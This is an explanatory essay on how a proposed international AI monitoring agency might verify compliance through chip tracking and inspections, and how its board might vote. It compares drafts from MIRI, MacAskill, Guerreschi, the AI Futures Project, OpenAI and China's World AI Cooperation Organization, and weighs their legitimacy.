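# Voting and Leadership in a Proposed Global AI Monitoring Agency

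## What the agency would monitor and who would make its decisions

A global AI monitoring agency would be an international body that checks whether the states and companies developing the most capable AI systems keep to agreed rules. No such agency exists as of December 2026, and the term covers a range of proposals under several names rather than one published charter. *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, called for an observatory as a step before more serious regulation. The initiative behind *Harnessing AI* plans a constituent assembly with votes weighted mainly by population and economic output. OpenAI has backed a body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026).

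The working precedents come from arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has around 100 inspectors. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) compares 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties. In treaties between two states, the parties sent their own inspectors 95% of the time. Treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time, about ten times the rate for two-party treaties. Hundreds of states can't easily organise inspections of one another, and a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political than another state's.

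Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, comes mostly from companies in two countries. This is a slight problem for supporters of a global agency, because the two countries could simply inspect each other. Thirty American inspectors, for example, monitored a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk from outside for thirteen years. The case for a wider body has to rest on everyone else's stake in the outcome. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) argues that they have such a stake because people anywhere can use a model once it is online, its harms cross borders, and the ability to build dangerous systems is likely to spread.

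### What inspectors would look at

A trained AI model is a set of files, which are easy to copy and hide. Training a frontier model is much harder to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips working together, sometimes for more than 100 days. Most verification proposals therefore start with compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes three tasks for a verifier: finding the chips, checking that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run, and confirming that tests of a finished model are genuine.

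Inspectors could find the chips by visiting data centres, where they would count the chips, check for tampering and install cameras. This would need no new technology. Chips could also be located remotely by having each one exchange signals with servers in several places. The delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. The weak point of this method is the secret key each chip uses to identify itself, because anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location.

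Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. But an agency would start with incomplete records of where existing chips are. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute.

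Members would agree to limit the compute that one training run may use, since compute is a rough proxy for how capable and risky the resulting model will be. Each large data centre would keep a log of what its chips did. Verifiers would re-run a sample of the logged jobs on hardware that both sides trust, and check whether the unexplained chip hours would be enough for a training run over the limit.

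Other methods need less access to secrets. Inspectors could measure power use, or cap the flow of data in and out of small groups of chips. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links but only a low-bandwidth external link could still be used to answer users' questions, but it could not efficiently join a bigger training run. The main worry is a training run spread over many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, which would force the agency to monitor fairly small data centres as well.

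Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, raise a different problem. The developer might hand over a weaker model than the one it uses. Sealed areas on a chip that run only code approved by both sides could help to prove that the model is the same, and could protect the developer's secrets during the test. They can't make the test a good one. MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart report warns that in 2026 AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, so it has a strong interest in making a halt verifiable. It is still candid about the gaps.)

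Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of their methods needed years of research, though physical access can often substitute for missing technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise combines checks on the chips, checks outside them and checks through personnel, including whistleblower programmes. Public information won't fill the gap, because Stanford HAI counted 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 as released without their training code. For some years, the agency would therefore depend heavily on entering buildings and talking to people, and someone would need the authority to order that.

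### The agency's organs, and one case from start to finish

International organisations commonly divide authority among four organs. Every member state has a seat in the assembly, which meets rarely and sets general policy. A smaller board makes most decisions between those meetings. The head, often called a director-general, runs the agency day to day, and the technical staff inspect, measure and report.

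Some designs divide the work among several bodies. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* includes a possible council for political decisions, a scientific commission, an agency that sets and monitors standards, a joint research lab and a way of settling disputes. Under that plan, the monitoring agency would not make the final political decisions, so the contest for control would move to the council.

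To see how the organs would work together, suppose a company in one member state declares a training run at a data centre with 10,000 AI chips. Over 30 days the chips provide 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours. The logs and the re-run samples account for 4.7 million of them, which leaves 2.5 million unexplained. The declared run would exceed the agreed limit if it had used another 2 million chip-hours.

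The company may have kept poor records or used the chips for work it considers secret, so the gap does not prove a breach. The technical staff report the gap to the head, who asks the state for an explanation and finds the answer inadequate. The head asks the board to order an inspection. Inspectors examine the machines on site, interview engineers and write a report. The board then votes on whether the state has broken the rules.

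If the state complies, the company stops the run or cuts it back, and perhaps accepts cameras. If the state refuses, the agency has few ways of its own to enforce compliance. As Trager and colleagues point out, the IAEA only refers violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto action. Trager and colleagues instead propose an organisation that would certify countries. Its members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and could also stop exporting chips to them. This threat would work better against a small state than against the country that supplies most of the others.

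The case could also stall much earlier. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, states have historically not used their right to demand a special inspection when a great power backed the suspected violator. They propose an automatic trigger, so that an anomaly in the compute data would open an inspection without any state having to accuse another. This would remove one political obstacle, but it would make the earlier decision about how large an anomaly must be to trigger an inspection more important.

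### Why control of the board matters

In a typical design the board would take or prepare these decisions:

- It sets the budget, and so the number and quality of inspectors. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million, by Andersson Sundén and colleagues' figures.
- It appoints the head, who decides which irregularities reach the board and in what words.
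- It fixes the technical limits, such as the size of run that needs permission. The chemical weapons protocols of 1997 still largely hold, but AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so these votes would come round often.
- It orders inspections on suspicion, or sets the trigger that opens them.
- It decides whether a state is in breach. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so this will often mean judging how dangerous a capability is.
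- It chooses the penalties, or recommends them to the members.

A group of states could protect itself by winning only the votes on the agency's budget and its head. It could then keep the agency too weak to find much, so no finding of breach would come to a vote.

A member's *vote share* is the percentage of all votes that it holds. Each of the 193 members of the UN General Assembly has one vote, or about 0.5%. When the Assembly approved a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026, the United States and Paraguay cast the two votes against it (Desmarais, 2026), and their votes counted equally.

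The *threshold* is the share of votes a decision needs to pass. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested approving the UN panel's reports by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority.

A *veto* is one member's power to block a decision alone. A charter can grant it explicitly, as the UN Charter does for the five permanent members of the Security Council. A voting threshold can also create one. If a decision needs at least a share T of all votes, any member with more than 1 − T can block it. At a threshold of 85%, a member with 16% of the votes has a veto, even if the charter doesn't mention one.

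*Legitimacy* has two senses, and an institution can have either kind without the other. *Normative legitimacy* is an institution's right to rule. One might argue that a board has it because every state bound by its decisions had a fair say in them. *Perceived legitimacy* is people's belief that the institution has that right. A survey in which most governments called the board's findings fair would be evidence of that belief.

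### How unevenly frontier AI is spread

The dispute over votes arises because the countries that build frontier AI have a modest share of the world's population. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The table compares these figures with population shares from Worldometer's *Most Populous Countries* and shares of output at market exchange rates. The output shares are derived from IMF projections in Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026* and Bursa's *The world's largest economies in 2026*.

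| | AI compute since 2022 | World output, 2026 | World population, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 25.7% | 4.2% |
| China | about 10% | 16.7% | 17.0% |
| All other countries | about 18% | 57.5% | 78.8% |

The compute column is an estimate from customs and production data, and it shows where chips are, not who owns them. Ownership is also concentrated, with five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) holding about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, again by Epoch AI's estimate. The American share of new chips has also risen, from 60–63% a year in 2022–2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI figures relayed by Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*.

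The two countries are much closer in the number of models they produce. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. These counts are rough because the list is hand-picked and a model with authors in two countries can count twice. In March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models in a chart that Dror Poleg built from Epoch AI's database.

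Which country has the larger economy also depends on the measure. At market exchange rates, the American economy is $11.2 trillion larger than China's. Adjusted for price differences between the countries, China's is larger by 11.7 trillion international dollars, according to IMF data reported in StatisticsTimes' *Projected World GDP Ranking* (2026).

If votes were weighted by compute, the United States could meet a two-thirds threshold alone. Weighting by population would give it 4.2% of the votes and India 17.8%, though the board would have power over an industry located largely in the United States. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* reports that in existing bodies, weighted votes make it easier to get powerful states to join, but expose weaker states to a higher risk of exploitation and are associated with lower compliance.

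## Proposed AI agencies and who controls each one

Some published designs describe an agency that would only monitor AI development, and others describe one that would also build AI. A project that builds frontier AI needs many billions of dollars, and the countries that pay for it will expect votes in proportion to their contributions. A monitoring agency costs far less and has no profits to share, so its members can't claim votes as investors. They have to base their claims on what they stand to lose, either because inspectors will enter their data centres or because they would suffer if the agency missed something.

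Most of the designs come from small research groups. The exception is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in 2026. Dozens of states have signed up to it. Several designs leave out basic rules, such as who appoints the agency's head.

### MIRI's council of two

The most detailed monitoring design comes from MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps that chips perform), about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission. The treaty body would not build any AI.

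Any country could join the agency, but an Executive Council would govern it. The council would start with only two members, the United States and China. It would set policy, adopt the budget and approve challenge inspections, which one state demands because it suspects another. It would also appoint the Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall them at any time. All of these decisions would require consensus. The Director-General would run a technical body, and each council member could veto that body's decisions.

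Because the council's two members decide by consensus, each can veto any decision. Under the article that creates the council, the United States or China could block a challenge inspection of a data centre in its own territory. The draft partly compensates by letting the two countries check on each other directly. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be on site for any training run above 10²² FLOP and approve it in writing.

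This rule would apply in every member country. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could finish a training run of 10²² FLOP in about a week. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a modest model would therefore need signatures from two foreign governments, either of which could refuse.

The Director-General would have one power that doesn't require prior approval, which is to change the training limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, so either country could end it by withholding approval.

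Scher and colleagues propose such a small council because no AI agreement can work without the United States and China, and because an agreement is quicker to change when fewer parties have to consent. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. A pause by the two countries alone might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

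That second estimate is awkward for the design because it means the halt depends on many countries obeying a council on which they have no seat. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to bring nearly everyone else in, and they leave room for the council to grow. But each new member would get the same veto under the consensus rule, so the original two would have a reason to keep others out. The council could invite selected states to join its debates without a vote. Only council members would fund the regular budget.

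A different version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It has the same training limits and much of the same technical machinery, but gives control to very different states. Each member would have one vote in a conference that would adopt the budget and elect ten of the fifteen members of the Executive Council, spread across the world's regions. The other five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council: the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom.

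Each member of this council has one vote, and none has a veto. A simple majority can order a challenge inspection, and two-thirds can appoint or recall the Director-General. The ten elected members could therefore send inspectors into an American data centre over the objections of all five permanent members. They could also choose the Director-General by themselves, because ten is exactly two-thirds of fifteen. The permanent members couldn't block either decision by staying away, since ten members make a quorum.

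The United States and China hold every council vote in one draft and two of fifteen in the other. The drafts also differ on how training runs are approved. In the website's version, the developer's government reports a run to the agency, and the run is approved if the agency neither responds nor asks for more time within 30 days. That version gives American and Chinese inspectors no special role. The drafts have similar limits and inspections but nearly opposite voting rules, so the technical needs of verification don't settle who should vote.

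Neither draft has an obvious place for Taiwan, despite TSMC's dominance of chip production. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could follow the agreement without signing it, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would then accept inspections without a vote on the rules.

### Votes by equity in "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a quite different project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). His "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on the international satellite organisation, would hire one or more AI companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can.

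The organization MacAskill proposes would be founded by nine countries. They are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries the chip industry depends on (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). China could buy in later as an ordinary member. MacAskill doesn't make it a founder because he assumes the United States would refuse to accept it as one, and he leaves Taiwan out to make it easier for China to join.

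Votes would follow equity, meaning each member's share of ownership:

- The United States would hold 52%.
- The other eight founders would hold 15% between them.
- Countries in good standing, which have agreed not to train frontier models on their own, would receive 10%. Half of this would be in equal parts and half by population.
- Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but companies would get no votes.

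The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win every ordinary vote alone and to block any proposal. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include which company gets the contract, what limits to set on the AI's values, when to release a model and whether a country is in good standing. To pass one, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points. The other founders have 15, so all nine founders together could narrowly pass a major decision. China couldn't block one alone even if it bought the whole 23%.

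The American share could also carry more than 52% of the votes. MacAskill doesn't specify whether unsold or company-owned shares count towards the vote total. If they don't, the United States would have 52 of the 77 remaining points, or 67.5%, before any of the 23% goes to other countries. That would be enough to make major decisions by itself.

His summary of the plan guards against this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree. With nine founders this means six, so any four could block a major decision. However, the draft treaty in the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, leaves out this condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes. The other eight founders, America's closest partners, would then fall far short of a blocking minority even if they acted together.

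Most other countries would have almost no say. If every country qualified for the shares reserved for those in good standing, India would receive about 0.9% of the equity. A board seat requires more than 1% of the investment. MacAskill doesn't describe a head for the organisation. But any decision outside the list of major ones needs only a simple majority, so the United States could presumably appoint one alone.

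The plan also has physical checks that don't depend on votes. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could trigger switches that disable the data centres. The trained model would be split into encrypted parts, one for each founder, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock it. MacAskill admits that the United States might not accept the switches.

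He made the votes so lopsided because he thinks that the plan can't work without the United States, that it would not accept less influence, and that the likely alternative is American control with no foreign partners. He calls the choice of members unjust to most of the world's population. The note is unfinished, and he doesn't plan to take it further. He has since become more doubtful that an international project is desirable.

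MacAskill distinguishes his project from a standards agency, but it would still do some monitoring. Members could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP only with the project's permission and under its oversight. The project would have a conflict of interest that a monitoring-only agency would not, because it would decide whether its own competitors could operate and would share its profits among the countries that vote.

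### Guerreschi's assembly

In *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* (2024), Rufo Guerreschi argues that an exclusive coalition led by the United States and other rich countries can't stop dangerous AI from spreading, because nearly every country would have to comply. Even if the coalition succeeded, he argues, a few states and companies would hold enormous power. Through his Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, he proposes that willing states call an assembly to write the charter of a new organisation.

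Guerreschi's model is the making of the United States Constitution. The process began with a meeting of five states in 1786, and nine of the thirteen states could bring the Constitution into force. This precedent is attractive because no single state could hold up the rest. Guerreschi criticises existing AI diplomacy for relying on vetoes and unanimous declarations.

Population and GDP would at first determine each state's votes in the assembly. His reasons are that states differ greatly in power and that three billion people can't read or have no internet access, which presumably rules out a direct vote by the world's citizens. He doesn't give a formula, but if the two measures counted equally, the shares of population and output given earlier would give the United States about 15% of the votes and China about 17%.

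Guerreschi expects this won't satisfy them. In the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Submittal to Future of Life Institute's "Call for proposed designs"*, he promises that all states can join on equal terms and that the assembly will be ready to give "AI superpowers" substantially more voting weight if they join at the same time. These promises seem incompatible. The extra weight has no upper limit, so the two countries could bargain for much of what MacAskill or MIRI would give them from the start.

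The resulting organisation would build AI in a public-private laboratory costing more than $15 billion, and would ban AGI that it considered unsafe. The laboratory is meant to attract states before the United States and China take part, since members would share in its technology and profits. An agency that only monitored AI would struggle to give countries without frontier AI such a reason to join.

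Guerreschi leaves the majority rule and the choice of a head to later negotiation. The first seven states and AI laboratories to join would agree on the assembly's initial rules and receive temporary economic and political advantages. These early members, some of which could be private companies, could therefore have more influence over the voting system than any large country that joined later.

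### Plan A and the missing decision procedure

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), co-written by Daniel Kokotajlo, presents its recommendation as a detailed story about the future. In this scenario, called Plan A, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 describes the membership as the United States and China "and by extension the rest of the world".

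Companies in several countries would keep developing AI, and a consortium of governments would steer their work. Governments could see how all large amounts of compute were being used, and research on AI training would be public. The United States and China could each destroy the other's AI chips, but either country would lose its own by doing so.

Only one sentence in the plan resembles a voting rule. It forbids training practices everywhere once "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" generally agree that they are unsafe. In the story's 2031 example, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that continues to learn after its release. Chinese regulators do not object, but American regulators want a ban because safety tests take place before release and would miss anything the model learned afterwards. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten each other,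 and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that this is not a decision procedure. The point of a treaty, on this view, is to replace open-ended bargaining with something narrower and more predictable. The critic's example is the World Trade Organization, whose system for settling disputes is supposed to allow results that a raw contest of power would not. (It is a mixed example. The organisation's appeals body stopped working in 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.)

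The critic doubts the gap is an accident. A procedure that suited the United States would tend to be unacceptable to China, and vice versa, and neither would want other countries to have the deciding vote. Before letting its rival destroy its most valuable industry, each government would also want to know how the two would settle disagreements by less drastic means.

In a reply, the Plan A side concedes that the plan has little structure. It says it debated how much to include, would welcome a better idea, and might work on one later. Its main defence is that open research and the mutual threat to chips would improve on the present situation, even if governments then had to improvise case by case.

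The critic answered that the lack of structure would make governments less likely to sign. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect missiles in the air. With AI, the warning would come from a panel of experts who often disagree, so each side would worry that the other might act on a false alarm or for some unrelated advantage.

The critic's argument is stronger when it comes to an agency's charter. Plan A may be better than no agreement, as claimed in the reply, but an agency needs to know whether a motion has passed, and nobody can calculate bargaining power before a vote. By the critic's estimate, American models are about eight months ahead, while China leads in batteries, rare earths, power plants and industrial robots. Each country would count the assets that favoured it. In the earlier case of the 2.5 million unexplained chip-hours, Plan A would let everyone see the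 gap but would not settle who could order an inspection.

MIRI's draft shows that two rivals can make decisions without a tiebreaker, as long as the treaty fixes what happens when they disagree. If the council can't reach consensus, the existing rules stay in force. Training runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, so the Chinese company's new method would remain forbidden at that scale until both countries accepted it. This default favours whichever side wants to keep a restriction, which suits MIRI's aim of a long halt. A government that wanted faster progress would see it as a serious flaw.

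### OpenAI's idea of a US-led body

OpenAI's version is much vaguer. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that on 13 May, hours before a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the company's vice president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, raised the idea of a US-led body with China as a member. He argued that the United States could use its lead in AI to create the body, and said it could resemble the IAEA. The Japan Times' *OpenAI floats idea of global AI governance body with U.S. and China* also reported the IAEA comparison.

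In the *Financial Times* on 1 July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a "US-led international forum" of government representatives, independent technical experts and others (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It would set standards, assess AI's capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules. Altman also argued that no single country should dominate AI, and that the forum could restrain commercial pressure on AI laboratories.

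In these reports, neither man described how members would vote, what majority they would need or how they would choose a head. "US-led" could mean that an American chairs the meetings, that the United States appoints the head, or that it holds a veto. China might accept an American chair, but it would have much less reason to accept rules that it could never block. OpenAI also has an interest in what "US-led" means, because the US government would lead the body that set standards for OpenAI and its Chinese competitors.

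Offering access to AI would give the forum some power over countries that can't develop it themselves, but less over China, which can build its own AI.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China was meanwhile setting up its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories included China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. None of the reports lists the United States as a signatory.

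Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam followed, signing on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November there were 38 founding members, according to a spokesman for China's foreign ministry whose remarks were reported in Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

The agreement's full text is hard to find and may not be public. The official announcements describe an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai. It will follow the purposes of the UN Charter and try to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. The announcements don't describe its organs, its voting rule, how it will choose a head or who will pay for it. A government thinking of joining would need to know all of this, and especially whether China has a permanent seat or any special rights as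 host.

On 6 November, China's legislature approved the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation in a one-sentence decision, published by Beijing Daily as *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). The foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first country to ratify the agreement and described the organisation as still in preparation. The announcements don't specify how many ratifications are needed for the agreement to take effect.

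*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. The Chinese foreign ministry emphasises practical cooperation and training for developing countries. Neither account mentions inspections or limits on training runs, so the organisation doesn't seem to be a monitoring agency. They also don't mention a laboratory that would build AI.

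Even with a monitoring role, the organisation would reach only one of the two leading AI states. It could inspect Chinese data centres if China agreed, but it could not inspect most of the world's AI compute while the United States did not take part.

It has still gone further than any of the other plans, because governments have signed it. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needed a seat at the table, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The 38 founders may well have such seats, but without the voting rule, outsiders cannot tell how much power each seat carries.

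### The designs side by side

In the table, "open" means that the published material leaves the point unsettled.

| Design | Would it build AI? | Who decides | Basis of votes | Majority rule and vetoes | Who picks the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement (Scher and colleagues) | No, it would halt and monitor | United States and China at first | Equal | Consensus, so each member has a veto | The council, by consensus |
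| Treaty draft on the book's website | No, it would halt and monitor | Council of 15, with 5 permanent and 10 elected members, and a conference of all members | One vote each | Simple majority for most council decisions, no veto | The council, by two-thirds |
| "Intelsat for AGI" (MacAskill) | Yes, and it would license other large training runs | Countries with more than 1% of the investment | Equity, with 52% for the United States | Simple majority, or two-thirds for major decisions; the United States can block anything | Open, but the United States could win the vote alone |
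| Guerreschi's assembly | Yes, and it would ban unsafe AGI | All states that join | Population and GDP at first, with possible extra weight for AI superpowers | Open | Open |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | No, it would steer what companies build | United States and China, then other countries | "Bargaining clout" | A weighted majority, with no procedure for counting it | Open |
| OpenAI's forum | Apparently not, but it would share access to AI | United States as leader, with China as a member | Open | Open | Open |
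| World AI Cooperation Organization | No sign of it, and no sign of monitoring | 38 founding members, including China | Open | Open | Open |

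## Whether a board run by the leading AI states would be legitimate

Inspectors would do much the same work under MIRI's two-member council as under the fifteen-member council in the book website's draft, but a country without a seat would have very different reasons to accept each council's decisions.

### Standards for judging a board

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two possible grounds for the European Union's authority: participation by the people, and solving problems for them. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) adds fairness, which can apply to how an organisation decides or to what it achieves.

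In a monitoring agency, fair participation would mean those affected by the rules have a say in making them. Fair procedure would mean the board judges a suspicious data centre in Texas by the same steps, and on the same evidence, as one in Kenya. Good results would mean the agency catches dangerous training runs in time. A council of two states might get good results quickly with almost no participation. Expanding it to 193 might let every state be heard, but the agency might then never get an inspector into an American data centre.

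Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, offer a standard for normative legitimacy, the right to rule. They argue that judgements of legitimacy help governments agree on whether a particular institution deserves support, since governments may agree that they need one while each would design it differently. The standard has to be lower than full justice, because people disagree about what justice requires and because progress towards it depends on working institutions.

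Legitimacy is more than usefulness. A legitimate institution gives those it governs a reason to comply even with rules they dislike. If the board were legitimate, Brazil would have some reason to respect a training limit it thought too low.

Buchanan and Keohane reject the simplest standard of legitimacy, state consent. Many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on, and requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. The consent of democratic states counts for more, but a weak democracy often has little practical choice but to join an important institution, so its consent isn't fully voluntary. The trade bans that Trager and colleagues propose for uncertified countries would add to the pressure to join. Democratic governments also tend to neglect people outside their borders. Buchanan and Keohane think full global democracy, with an equal say for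 every person, isn't feasible because there is no worldwide political community and no structure through which one could exercise control.

Their own standard has several parts:

- **Consent.** Democratic states that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent.
- **Minimal morality.** The institution does not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of the least controversial human rights.
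- **Comparative benefit.** It provides something that states could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do significantly better.
- **Integrity.** Its conduct roughly matches its own procedures and declared goals.
- **Openness to challenge.** Outsiders can get the information they need to check all this, and can contest whom the institution answers to.

None of these conditions is absolute. An institution that lacks integrity might still be legitimate if the alternatives were bad enough and it had the will and resources to correct itself. Not every democracy has to consent, either. In Buchanan and Keohane's example, a body set up to restrain unjust wars would hardly lose its legitimacy because a democracy waging one objected to it. Supporters of an AI agency could say the same about American opposition, but the comparison assumes that the American companies are doing something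 wrong, which the US government would dispute.

Openness would be unusually difficult for an AI agency. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car, and they think outsiders may presume the worst of both. But the agency would have good reasons to keep chip logs and model designs secret. From outside, a board protecting trade secrets would look much like one covering up for its members. The board could reduce suspicion by publishing how each member voted, its reasons, and the number of inspections it had refused.

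### The case against control by a few

The main argument against a board of leading AI states can be put in four steps:

1. People should have a say in decisions that seriously affect them.
2. The board's decisions about frontier AI would seriously affect people everywhere.
3. If only the leading AI states sat on the board, most of the world's people would have no say, even through their governments.
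4. Therefore, the board would lack the right to make those decisions.

Philosophers call the first premise the *all-affected principle*. It seems plausible, but it is very broad. A murder trial seriously affects the victim's family, but nobody thinks they should vote on the verdict. They might have a right to speak or to hear the court's reasons, which is a weaker kind of say. The argument therefore needs a further step to get from "a say" to votes on the board.

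A narrower principle would give a say to everyone whom the rules bind. How many countries could claim a say on this basis depends on the agency's compute limits. MIRI's limits are low enough to cover a university's modest training run, so nearly every country would have people under the board's direct authority. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, as in MacAskill's plan, would directly restrict only a handful of companies for now. Lower limits therefore make it harder to justify excluding other countries from the board.

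Neither principle settles whether votes should be equal. In *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, Lefkowitz (2016) objects that the philosopher Thomas Christiano's principles seem to imply that law made by equal votes is illegitimate when the stakes are unequal. Lefkowitz argues that the problem remains even if states with more at stake put more effort into the negotiations, because what matters most is who holds the authority to make the rules, and effort doesn't change that.

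The burden of inspections and halted projects would fall mostly on the United States and China, which supports allocating votes by AI capability. But if the danger is a catastrophe that could kill people anywhere, an Indonesian has as much to lose as a Californian, and Indonesia has more to lose than California because more people live there. This supports allocating votes by population. Allocating them only by capability would ignore the risk of catastrophe, which is the reason for having the agency.

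The board in the third premise is hypothetical, but AI diplomacy has already followed the same pattern. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, examined which countries had taken part in seven major AI initiatives outside the UN, ranging from the OECD's AI principles of 2019 to the Seoul ministerial declaration of 2024. Of the UN's 193 member states, 118 had taken part in none, and another 21 in only one. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had taken part in all seven.

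All 29 states in the UN's group for Western Europe and similar countries had joined at least one initiative, compared with 6 of 54 African states, 10 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 8 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean.

These figures somewhat overstate the exclusion. The sample leaves out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, and it includes the G7 and G20, which most states can't join. It also stops in 2024, before the UN created its scientific panel and before African and Asian states helped to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. Signing a declaration is also a poor measure of influence. China, for example, isn't among the seven states that took part in everything in the sample, yet negotiators of any serious AI agreement couldn't ignore it.

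*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) gives some reason to think that the missing states would have asked for something different. The "Global Majority" here means countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have been economically marginalised and whose people others have treated as racial minorities. The paper describes a cycle in which the countries with the most AI resources also set the rules, which then protect their lead. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy includes risks that European law doesn't classify in the same way, such as electronic waste, data centres that threaten water supplies, and the loss of African knowledge and cultural identity.

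However, a monitoring agency that checks large training runs would have little to do with most of those concerns. It couldn't fix poor internet access, which Okolo and Raji put at 27% of people in low-income countries, or make models work better in African languages. Their evidence is more relevant to an agency that also built or distributed AI. For a monitoring-only agency, the outsiders' best argument for having a say is that they would share the danger if the agency failed.

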